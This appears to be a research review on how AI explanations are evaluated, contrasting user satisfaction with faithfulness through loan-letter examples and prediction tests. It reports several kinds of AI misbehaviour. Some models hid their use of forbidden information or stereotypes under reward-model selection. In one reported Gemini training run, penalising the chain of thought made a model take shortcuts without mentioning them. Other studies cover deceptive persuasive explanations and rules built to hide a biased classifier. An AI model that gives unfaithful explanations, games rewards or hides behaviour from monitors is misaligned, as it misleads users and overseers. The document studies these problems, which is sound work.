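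The rating of explanatory power is closer to what satisfaction questionnaires aim to measure, and the study's result for it is inconclusive. The informative group's ratings were about 0.3 standard deviations higher, but a study with 63 people in each group would detect a true difference of that size only about 40% of the time. So participants may well have noticed, to some extent, that the informative messages were more helpful.

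Two other findings count against the idea that any explanation satisfies people. First, placebic explanations did not satisfy people more than no explanation (p = 0.61), although the researchers had predicted that they would. This comparison used satisfaction with the practice, because the group without messages had no agent to rate. Second, two of the three ratings correlated with performance. People who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice and thought that the messages had explained more.

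These correlations are moderate, since a correlation of −0.39 means that the ratings and the errors share about 15% of their variation. They could arise simply because participants rated the practice by how much money they had just made. Participants saw their error and bonus after every test answer and filled in the survey only after the test. Shymanski and colleagues similarly conclude that the ratings depended more on how well people had done than on which explanations they had received. Someone who did well after placebic messages, perhaps through arithmetic skill, might give those messages undeserved credit.

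### The chess study

The earlier Tulsa experiment, in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used the same three kinds of group. Online workers solved up to ten practice puzzles about two chess tactics, the fork and the pin, and then up to five test puzzles. When they made a wrong move in practice, the agent recommended the right one. The placebic message added, "This move is the most advantageous." The informative one gave the tactical reason, for example that the pawn now attacked the king and the rook at once.

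People scored higher on each puzzle the fewer moves and seconds they needed. In the test, the informative group averaged 0.129, the placebic group 0.102 and the group without explanations 0.110. As in the pension task, the informative group scored higher than the placebic group (p = 0.024) but not significantly higher than the group without explanations. The placebic group had scored highest in practice (0.130), when the agent was helping, but its score dropped in the test, when people worked alone.

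None of the three ratings differed significantly among the groups. If anything, people who had received informative messages rated the messages' explanatory power lower, the opposite of the tendency in the Social Security study. With 96 respondents and no equivalence test, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the groups were equally satisfied. The screen also blurred briefly whenever the agent gave an explanation, which may have annoyed the two groups that received explanations.

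The performance result also has a weakness, because the researchers excluded 163 of the 371 attempts at test puzzles. These attempts were unfinished, took more than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. Excluding them could distort the comparison if one group failed more often, but each group kept about 56% of its attempts, so the exclusions probably didn't produce the difference.

In both studies, informative explanations led to better test results than placebic ones, but satisfaction with the agent did not reflect this difference, and placebic explanations did not satisfy people more than no explanation. The last result conflicts with the rise in trust that Eiband and colleagues found, but the studies measured different attitudes. A person may trust an app more for giving a reason without enjoying it more.

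### Empty explanations and unfaithful ones

The placebic messages in both Tulsa studies were true, since filing at 70 did produce the most benefits according to the calculator. The messages left out the reason for the answer but did not give a false one, so the experiments varied how informative an explanation was, not how faithful it was. Shymanski and colleagues treat random, misleading and false explanations as a separate category, and suggest comparing them with placebic and informative ones in future work.

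The results still have some bearing on faithfulness. Without knowing anything about the system, a reader can notice that a message only repeats the answer, but noticing that a plausible reason is false requires some knowledge of the model. If people do not rate an agent lower for a fault that is visible in the text, they are unlikely to do so for one that is hidden. This is a reasonable inference about someone like the loan applicant, who sees one decision and one letter.

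Wrong explanations may be less satisfying when people get feedback. If the agent had told participants that people with long lives should file early, anyone who believed it would have lost money in the test and seen the errors on the screen. Ratings of explanatory power rose and fell with performance, so this false rule might have scored lower than the empty messages did.

A false reason that led to good answers would be much harder to catch. If most of the fictional people with large pensions had also had long lives, the agent could have said, "This person has a large pension, so they should file later." Participants who followed that rule would have earned good bonuses and probably rated the agent well, at least until they saw someone with a large pension and a short life.

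## What happens when explanations are chosen or trained to score well?

A flawed questionnaire does limited harm when a researcher uses it only to measure explanations. If the refused applicant rates her letter highly, the researcher overestimates the letter but doesn't change it. Ratings can do more harm when the bank uses them to decide which letters to send, because they then affect the explanations applicants receive. The bank might draft many versions and keep the one readers like best, or train a language model on thousands of ratings so that its letters score higher.

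Herman (2017) gave an early warning about this in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, a position paper without experiments. Herman divides explanations into descriptive and persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation matches the model as closely as its format allows, while a persuasive explanation gives up some of that match to suit the reader's preferences, knowledge or expectations. This use of "persuasive" is broader than the everyday one and doesn't imply dishonesty. For example, trimming a large decision tree so that a person can understand it makes it more persuasive.

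Herman worried that evaluation by people favours persuasive explanations. People understand and trust a model more when it fits their expectations. If a reader misunderstands how the model works, an explanation may therefore score higher by agreeing with that misunderstanding than by describing the model. Researchers then publish the highest-scoring methods and others copy them, so a whole field could drift towards persuasive explanations without anyone intending it. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) applies the distinction to language models, whose free-text explanations researchers often regard as persuasive.

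### The best of 100 letters

Suppose the bank drafts 100 letters about the same refusal and sends the one with the highest rating. Assume that ratings, persuasiveness and faithfulness are all normally distributed across the drafts, and measure each in standard deviations from the average draft. The highest of 100 ratings will then be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If ρ is the correlation between the ratings and some other quality, the winner's expected gain in that quality is:

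expected gain = ρ × 2.5

| Quality | Correlation with ratings | Expected gain | Chance that the winner is below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | 0.9 | +2.3 | Almost none |
| Faithfulness, if weakly related to ratings | 0.1 | +0.25 | About 40% |
| Faithfulness, if readers prefer less faithful drafts | −0.3 | −0.75 | About 78% |

With a correlation of 0.1 between ratings and faithfulness, choosing the top-rated letter gives only slightly better faithfulness than drawing one at random, although the chosen letter will look far better than the rest. Choosing by a test on the model that correlated 0.6 with faithfulness would have yielded a letter about 1.5 standard deviations more faithful than average.

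Choosing the highest-rated explanations does harm when ratings correlate negatively with faithfulness, as could easily happen with the bank's letters. Readers expect a bank to look at income, so they would give lower ratings to drafts that correctly cite the postcode. If the model had decided on income, the same expectation would help the faithful drafts. A correlation near zero is also realistic, since researchers have found that the plausibility of a language model's explanations does not indicate how well people can use them to predict the model's answers on altered cases.

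The example probably understates what training can do. Choosing from 1,000 drafts instead of 100 would raise the winner's rating only from 2.5 to about 3.2 standard deviations above average, because the bank can pick only from existing letters. Training produces new letters, and the old correlation between looking sensible and being faithful may not hold for them. Sensible-looking drafts may have been fairly faithful at first because their writers were trying to describe the model, and that reason no longer applies once the writer is trying to score well.

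### A biased model with acceptable reasons

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, optimised explanations for approval to see how far they could mislead people. They used bail decisions, in which a US judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. First they showed 47 law students the 37 features in a set of court records and asked which a model should use and which it should leave out. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

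The researchers then built a classifier that instead used race and gender and ignored the two features that the students wanted. They trained and tested it on records of about 32,000 defendants, and it was right in 83% of the test cases. Because the classifier was a short list of if-then rules, the researchers could show some participants exactly how it worked, which gave them a baseline for how much people would trust it if they knew.

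A program produced the explanations by searching for other lists of rules that were simple and gave the same outputs as the classifier. Lakkaraju and Bastani created the most misleading version by excluding race and gender from the search and favoring lists that included the desired features. Of the 47 students, 41 went on to the main experiment, where each saw either the classifier or one of three explanations and answered whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

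| Rules shown | Match with the classifier's outputs | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Race and gender, plus the wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| None of those four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| The wanted features, without race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

The paper reports that the last explanation raised trust by a factor of 9.8. The percentages suggest that this compares eight of nine students with one of 11, so the exact multiple is unreliable. But a difference that large would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 such experiments. Leaving out race and gender accounts for most of the increase, and the students gave the same reason in their comments.

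The students reasoned well from the rules they saw. Almost all of those whose rules included race and gender refused to trust the model. The others had no way of knowing that the model used race and gender, and a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, did not help enough.

### How correlated features hide the real ones

Lakkaraju and Bastani use "fidelity" for the share of cases in which an explanation gives the same output as the model. This is weaker than faithfulness, as their simplest proof shows. Suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal, and outputs "yes" when x₂ is at least 0. An explanation that applies the same rule to x₁ instead will match every output, even though the model never uses x₁.

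Real features are seldom perfectly correlated, but the argument still works approximately. Imagine a substitute model that may not use race. If race can be guessed fairly well from the other features, the substitute might copy the biased classifier in all but 2 of 100 cases. Suppose that a readable list of rules copies the substitute in all but 1 of 100. The rules can then disagree with the biased classifier in at most 3 of 100 cases, because every disagreement has to come from one of the two steps:

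disagreement(rules, biased model) ≤ disagreement(rules, substitute) + disagreement(substitute, biased model)

The bank's letter works in the same way, although income matches only 80 of 100 decisions. If low incomes and marked-down postcodes coincided more closely, income could match 98 decisions and the letter would still be false. The bank could then cite the applicant's satisfaction and an excellent fidelity score to defend it.

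Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students explore different explanations and ask how the model treated particular groups. Only one trusted the model. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that probing a model helps people recognize a misleading explanation.

### Reward models that read only the text

Developers of language models optimise for ratings on a much larger scale. In the usual form of preference training, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which response people would prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce responses that score higher. A typical reward model receives the prompt and the response, but no information about how the language model reached its answer. Like the applicant comparing two banks' letters, it therefore lacks the information needed to identify which explanation is true.

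In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, algebra problems and a "math book" containing the solutions, which they told it not to use. In a second task, the model had to choose "his" or "her" in a sentence about someone in a given occupation, without relying on stereotypes. They generated 16 responses to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest.

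| Measure | Single response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra: correct answers | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Algebra: response admits using the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Pronouns: stereotyped answers | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| Pronouns: response admits relying on the occupation | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The algebra results are less dramatic than they look. On 254 test questions, the number of responses that mentioned the copying fell from about seven to about four. Selection also did not clearly make the model depend more on the solution. The model was more accurate when the prompt contained the right solution than when it contained an unrelated one, but this advantage shrank slightly with selection, from 18.8 to 15.0 percentage points. Selection raised accuracy, but the model left nearly all of its copying unmentioned.

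The pronoun task is better evidence of harm. The gap in stereotyped answers between the original sentences and versions with a neutral word such as "person" grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, so the selected responses relied on the occupation more often. But admissions of this reliance rose by only 7 points.

Ferreira and colleagues also trained the model on pairs of responses that the reward model had ranked highest and lowest. In seven of eight comparisons, the effect of the forbidden information increased, while admissions grew by less or fell, seemingly because an admission reveals that the model broke an instruction. The reward model gave correct answers high scores but marked them down if the response admitted to using the solution. A response that used the solution without saying so scored well both for being correct and for appearing to follow the instruction.

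*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports a similar preference when GPT-4o acted as the reward model. The researchers compared faithful and unfaithful responses that gave the same answer to the same question. The unfaithful response got the higher score in 63% to 71% of pairs, depending on which reasoning model wrote them. The faithful responses admitted that a cue in the prompt had influenced the answer, which may have made them look biased. Both experiments used situations in which a faithful explanation would be embarrassing, as it would be in the bank's letter, but they do not show that preference training makes all explanations less faithful.

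### Preferred explanations and useful ones

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that people did not make better decisions with the explanations they preferred. Better decisions might have led a developer to accept some loss of faithfulness. Participants decided whether a Reddit post was written by a person or an AI. The explanations pointed to things to look for in the post, such as informal emotional language, without giving a verdict.

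The researchers collected 18,891 human preferences between such explanations and trained a version of the open model Qwen 3.6 on them. They trained another version to produce explanations that lead people to the right answer, using a simulator built from 21,263 real decisions. In the final experiment, with 1,277 participants, people who saw only the post were right 50.2% of the time. With explanations from the version trained on preferences, accuracy was between 51.2% and 55.2%, the range for all five comparison methods. With explanations from the version trained using the simulator, people were right 63.8% of the time.

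Most of the methods produced explanations that made AI-written posts seem human. Under 40% of their explanations of these posts highlighted features that readers associate with AI, compared with 81.4% for the version trained on decisions. For example, an explanation could describe the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous too" as informal and emotional, which suggests a human author, or as a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests an AI.

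The improvement concerns people's decisions, not the faithfulness of the explanations. The training reward depended on whether the simulated reader would answer correctly, not on whether the explanation described how Qwen had judged the post. Training would therefore have encouraged a made-up reason if it helped people reach the right answer.

### AI judges

Evaluators increasingly ask language models to rate explanations because this costs much less than recruiting people. It also makes the bank's choice among 100 letters very easy. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language-model judges on explanations of film recommendations. The judges gave nearly nine million ratings on six statements, including "I am satisfied with the explanation" and one about whether the explanation convinced them to watch the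 film.

The recommender found films by following links in a database, so the researchers knew the real route to each recommendation. For example, it recommended *Dark Water* to a user who had watched *Interstellar* because both are dramas. A language model wrote explanations from 18 prompts, only some of which contained the route or the user's viewing history. When a prompt contained neither, the model invented a taste or a history for the user.

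The researchers also asked 216 people to rate explanations from five of the prompts. The table shows the average over all six statements, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Information given to the writing model | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Neither route nor history; lay reader; aim of transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| History; lay reader; aim of transparency | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| History; lay reader | 3.49 | 3.47 |
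| History only | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The real route | 3.12 | 2.61 |

People gave the highest average rating to explanations that could have been right about the user or the system only by luck. Their lead over the next three was small, and the order among them may not mean much. The low score for explanations written from the true reason is a larger and more reliable difference, and the AI judges also rated these explanations low. A developer who followed either the human or the AI ratings would have rejected the only version written from the true reason.

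The explanations based on the real route probably scored lower because they were short and unconvincing, not because they were true. They were only about 28 words long, and both people and AI judges tended to rate longer texts higher (correlations of 0.46 and 0.51). The real reason, a shared genre, was also a rather weak argument for a particular film. A developer who tried to raise the score by asking for longer, richer explanations would have encouraged the model to add reasons that the recommender never used.

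The AI judges also had little information for checking whether an explanation had invented a user's preference. They had to imagine being the user, and saw only the recommendation, the explanation and three films from the user's history. Wardatzky and colleagues advise developers to check factual accuracy separately, because neither people nor language models detected false content reliably.

### Persuasion about the world

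*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,192 participants. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations did. They also changed beliefs more than deceptive verdicts without explanations, so adding an explanation made a false verdict more convincing instead of helping people see through it.

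*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations instead of single explanations. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against.

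People also gave the misleading AI better reviews:

| Rating in the first experiment | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of its arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Information that was new to the participant (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Adversarial to collaborative (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Increase in trust in generative AI (on a 1–7 scale) | 0.52 | 0.37 |

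An automated fact-check classified 26.5% of the AI's claims for the theories as false, compared with 11.8% of its claims against them, so the less accurate arguments got the higher ratings. One likely reason is that participants had picked theories they half believed, so an AI arguing for those theories was agreeing with its user.

The difference in trust is small (0.15 points), and Costello and colleagues had not registered that comparison in advance. In the second experiment, with ordinary GPT-4o, the difference was similar but not quite significant (p = 0.078). In one sentence about the pooled results of all four experiments, they report higher ratings and trust for the AI that argued against the theories. This contradicts the abstract, the discussion and the results of the individual experiments, so that sentence probably swaps the two conditions by mistake.

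These findings are about whether claims are true, not whether explanations are faithful. A language model can argue for a true claim with reasons that played no part in producing its output, or accurately describe how it reached a false one. The experiments are still relevant because they show that a listener who cannot check an argument may trust its source more when the argument is worse. Readers have even less chance to check an explanation of a model's hidden reasoning.

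Costello and colleagues also found that telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its effect in favour of the theories from 11.9 points to 4.6. The remaining effect came partly from true statements chosen to mislead. Explanations can mislead in the same way, especially since people like them to be selective. For example, a letter could mention only the applicant's three points for income.

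### A penalty on written reasoning

In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's chain of thought. A shortcut is a way of earning the training reward without doing the task properly, such as passing a test by exploiting a gap in it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main passage.

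During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the beginning to 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by about 26%, unmentioned ones became about four times as common.

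In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the percentages may not apply to larger runs.

The accident differs from optimising for satisfaction. Nobody was rating how clear or convincing the reasoning was, and the model was not writing it to please a user. The training signal penalised a particular kind of content, whereas a satisfaction score rewards a general impression. It also directly penalised openness, which a satisfaction score would do only if readers disliked what an honest explanation revealed.

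In both kinds of training, a model can improve its score by changing the text without changing what the text is supposed to describe. A monitor who counted mentions of shortcuts in Google's run would have seen a 61% improvement while the underlying behaviour got worse. Similarly, a bank that trained its letter-writing model on satisfaction could see ratings rise each month while its loan model kept using postcodes.

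### Deliberate manipulation and unintended harm

Chromik and colleagues argued in 2019 that explanations can contain "dark patterns". The term comes from interface design, where it means a feature that steers people against their own interests, such as a cancellation button hidden at the bottom of a page. Ehsan and Riedl later introduced the term "explainability pitfalls" for harmful effects that occur without any intent to manipulate.

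The rules about bail would be a dark pattern if a company used them to sell its biased model. Google's training accident is a pitfall, because its engineers did not mean to penalise the reasoning. Many cases will be less clear. For example, when Naveed and colleagues asked ChatGPT for convincing explanations, they wanted to persuade people but not to deceive them.

Whether the bank meant to mislead matters for deciding who is to blame, but it may make no difference to the applicant. Suppose the bank tries 100 letter templates and keeps the one that draws the fewest complaints. Templates that mention postcodes produce angry replies, so they drop out within weeks. Everyone involved may believe they are making the letters clearer. A rule that forbids staff to deceive applicants would not cover this, because no one has tried to deceive them. A test on the model would reveal the false reason whether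 or not anyone intended it.

### Training on more than the text

Herman suggested that researchers should first produce the most accurate explanation possible in a given format and test it without human ratings, then simplify it for readers as a separate step. For instance, they might fit a decision tree 40 levels deep and cut it to ten. They could then measure how much accuracy is lost with each cut. But comparing only outputs would not be enough, because Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading rules matched the classifier in 98.2% of cases.

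Ferreira and colleagues gave their reward model the information it lacked by swapping the solution in the math book for an unrelated one and recording whether the language model's answer changed. The reward model could then penalise responses that relied on the solution without mentioning it, and the language model produced fewer misleading explanations. The method works only if the developer already suspects a particular input, such as the postcode in the bank's case.

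In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and Pérez-Ortiz (2026) went further and used faithfulness tests as the training reward. They changed the input, observed whether the model's decision changed, and rewarded the model for disclosing the factors that had made a difference. Optimising for such a test also has risks, as the inflated deletion scores described earlier show, so the researchers looked for signs that the models were gaming the reward.

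The training carried over only weakly from one kind of change to another. After training on randomly inserted words, Llama-3.1-8B became somewhat better at disclosing the influence of phrases that revealed the user's opinion. Qwen3-8B did not, and training on those phrases did not transfer to inserted words either. If the bank's model behaved like this, training it to disclose the influence of a postcode might not make it disclose that its decision also depended on the application being sent after midnight.

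## Does testing whether people can predict the model solve the problem?

A rating depends only on what the reader sees and expects, so two banks that send the same letter get the same score. The score on a prediction test, or test of simulatability, also depends on how the model behaves. The reader predicts what the model will do, the researcher runs the model, and the score is the share of predictions that match.

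Researchers use two versions of the test. In forward simulation, people see a new input, such as another applicant's file, and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input together with the model's output and predict what the model would do if the input were changed, for instance if the refused applicant earned £20,000 more. In either version, the usual measure of an explanation is a difference:

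gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

The subtraction is needed because people can often predict a model without any help. Someone who knows that banks tend to refuse poor applicants will get many loan decisions right before reading any of the letters.

The test also has to prevent leakage, where an explanation gives away the output that people are meant to predict. If the applicant reads that the bank refused her because of her income and is then asked what the model decided, she will answer correctly whether or not the letter is faithful.

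### The loan letter as a prediction test

Suppose that the bank's letter states an income cut-off and that readers apply it to other applicants without slips. They will predict the model correctly for the 80 applicants in every 100 whose income and postcode point to the same decision, and wrongly for the other 20. Suppose also that people without a letter get 60% right on any set of applicants. The result then depends on which applicants the researcher puts in the test:

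| Test cases | False letter (income) | Gain | True letter (postcode) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, 20% in conflict | 80% | +20 | 100% | +40 |
| Half in conflict | 50% | −10 | 100% | +40 |
| All in conflict | 0% | −60 | 100% | +40 |

If d is the share of test cases in which income and postcode conflict, and b is people's accuracy without a letter, the false letter raises accuracy by (1 − d) − b. When b is 60%, the letter appears to help people understand the model as long as conflicts make up less than 40% of the test. A researcher who drew applicants at random would report a gain of 20 points, even though the letter's stated reason played no part in any decision.

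The baseline can also hide the problem. If people assume that banks go by income even without a letter, their accuracy is already 1 − d, so the false letter has a gain of zero in every row and would look useless instead of misleading.

Counterfactual simulation makes it easier to find cases that separate the stated cause from the real one, because the researcher can create them. For example, she can raise the applicant's income above the cut-off and change nothing else. A reader who believed the letter will predict approval, but the model will refuse again. This exposes the false cause even if the researcher never suspected the postcode. Finding a cause that the letter left out is harder, because she has to think of it first. Changing only the applicant's first name wouldn't help, because the reader would correctly predict the same decision whichever letter they saw.

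### Hase and Bansal's experiment

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both versions of the test with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. Another predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs on new cases. They then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs on the new cases again. The explanations covered only the study examples, so they could not reveal the answers. In the counterfactual test, the students predicted the model's output on an edited input, first without and then with an explanation of its output on the original input.

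Hase and Bansal also included equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, so that nobody could score well just by working out the true answer. They required a prediction for every case, because a very narrow explanation can look accurate if people are allowed to skip cases.

They compared five methods. LIME lists a few words or fields with weights from a simple approximation of the model around one input. Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the output. Prototype shows the most similar known case, and is a specially built model rather than an add-on to an existing one. Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that would flip the output, and Composite combines all four. The table gives the gains in percentage points. The first two gain columns pool both versions of the test, and the next two pool both kinds of data.

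| Method | Reviews | Census | Forward | Counterfactual | Rating (reviews, census) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 | 4.8, 5.4 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 | 3.9, 5.0 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 | 4.5, 4.2 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 | 3.9, 4.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 | 4.5, 5.1 |

Only LIME on census records (p = 0.014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032) produced statistically significant gains. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 comparisons, so even these are not very secure. The margins of error were 8 to 13 points either way, so several of the other methods may have helped by a useful amount without the study detecting it. No group took the test twice without explanations, so some of any improvement could come from seeing the same material a second time.

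The last column gives ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, for the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" This question is closer to faithfulness than any item in the satisfaction scale. On census records, composite explanations had the second-highest average rating but the smallest gain, while LIME had the highest rating and the largest gain.

Hase and Bansal tested directly whether students who rated an explanation higher were more likely to predict the edited case correctly, and found no evidence that they were. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Hase and Bansal say explicitly that they had not shown that ratings don't predict understanding, though people often cite the result that way. The data do not rule out an increase of 5 points per step, which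 would add up to about 30 points between the lowest rating and the highest.

### Precision and generality

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied counterfactual simulation to explanations that language models write about their own answers. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca. It answered yes, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. This explanation was sensible but misleading about the model. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite.

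Chen and colleagues had language models write altered questions for each explanation. People then inferred the model's answer to each one, or marked it as impossible to infer. Two scores follow:

- precision = the share of inferable questions on which the inference matches the model's actual answer;
- generality = 1 − the average similarity between pairs of inferable questions.

If readers can infer the model's answers to six of ten altered questions and five of those inferences are right, precision is 83%. Generality is higher when an explanation applies to a wider variety of questions. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork", although its precision would be lower for most models.

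Precision would expose the bank's false letter as long as some of the altered questions raised the applicant's income. If they all lowered it, the reader would infer refusal, the model would refuse, and the letter would score 100%. Precision could also miss an incomplete letter, such as one that named the postcode but left out that the model also counts late-night applications against people. Readers could not infer the model's decision on an application sent at noon, so that question would be excluded from the calculation.

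The table shows precision on two tasks: answering yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and picking the better of two replies. People made the inferences in the first task, and GPT-4 made them in the second.

| Explanation | Factual questions (people) | Choice of reply (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 77.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-3.5, written after the answer | 76.8% | 85.2% |
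| GPT-4, chain of thought | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4, written after the answer | 83.9% | 91.5% |

Writing the reasoning before the answer made no clear difference. The published version of *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2024) adds a comparison with people, who explained their own answers and then answered the altered questions. The people's explanations had a precision of 91.5%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4's on the same examples.

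These percentages are accuracy levels, not gains, because nobody made predictions without the explanations. Guessing would already give about 50% on yes-or-no questions. As a check, Chen and colleagues forced a model to argue for the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. The measure is therefore sensitive to an explanation's content, at least when the explanation is badly wrong.

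Another group of people rated the explanations for plausibility, meaning whether they were factually correct and logically coherent. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.012), although the raters agreed with each other moderately well (0.388). This is the most direct evidence that people's approval of an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps them predict the model.

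The true correlation is probably somewhat higher than 0.012. For the factual questions, readers could infer an answer to only 59% of the ten altered questions, so each precision score was based on about six inferences, and scores that rough would weaken any measured correlation. The researchers also compared only four explanations of each question, all from two related models. A wider range might have shown a stronger correlation, because readers would probably have found many of the forced explanations implausible as well as unhelpful.

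Chen and colleagues concluded that training a model on human approval may not make its explanations more precise. This is a cautious inference from the correlation, since they did not train a model to test it. Later evidence from training is mixed. Ferreira and colleagues found that selection by a reward model could increase how much of a forbidden influence went unmentioned. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* includes a small analysis of the open model Olmo 3, whose explanations seemed to become better guides to its behaviour during post-training, the later stage of training that usually includes preference training and other steps.

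### Self-explanations that help

The main experiment in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* is the strongest recent evidence that models' explanations of themselves are informative. The researchers gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of people from seven datasets and asked them to judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to resign. They then looked in the same dataset for a real case that differed in at most two features. Five other language models, rather than people, predicted the model's answer to the second case, with and without seeing its explanation of the first.

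Because a gain of 10 points means more when there is little room left to improve, the researchers divide it by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Raising accuracy from 70% to 80% gives a normalised gain of 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 33%. All 18 models had positive normalised gains, from 11.0% to 36.5%, so in the best cases explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. Some of the remaining mistakes were unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have achieved a gain of only 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%.

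Averages like these can hide very bad explanations. All five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

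The researchers also replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. A model's own explanation was better, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the advantage was small:

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
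| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

Between 88% and 95% of the normalised gain remained when the explanation came from a different model with no access to how the first one reached its answer. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from a sensible account of why someone might give that answer, which helps prediction because different models weigh age or chest pain in similar ways. The evidence of faithfulness is much weaker than the headline gain suggests. Such an account would also fail for the bank, whose model does not decide as an outsider would expect.

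Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations in that kind of situation, when a model had done something unusual or made a mistake. Explanations from two untrained Qwen models did not improve predictions by five AI predictors of different strengths. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims about changed inputs, and those claims were often wrong. The two results are compatible because explanations seem to help when a model behaves roughly as expected, which is when people need them less.

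How well explanations help people predict a model also depends on the task. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) found that explanations helped users predict how a model would summarise altered news stories, but left much more room for improvement when the model gave medical suggestions. Predicting medical advice depends on the medical information the model has learned as well as on how it reasons, and users may learn little about the rest of that information from an explanation of one case.

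### When AI systems make the predictions

Most of the recent results come from AI predictors and may not hold for people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tested both. The explanations raised accuracy by an average of about 31 percentage points for a weaker AI judge and about 15 for a stronger one. Human participants, who saw a subset of the material, gained only 2 points. They made 700 predictions in each round, so the gain was about 14 more correct answers, which could easily be due to chance.

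Part of this gap may come from the scoring. The AI judges could decline to guess, and if declining counted as a mistake, explanations would have raised accuracy just by making the judges more willing to answer. The judges were also poor substitutes for these participants, since an AI judge and a person gave the same yes-or-no prediction only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but their readers had stricter instructions about what counted as a valid inference.

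Participants' comments show how an explanation can make people's predictions less accurate. One person read an explanation that compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. The comparison was persuasive but did not determine the model's next answer. Participants did better when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question.

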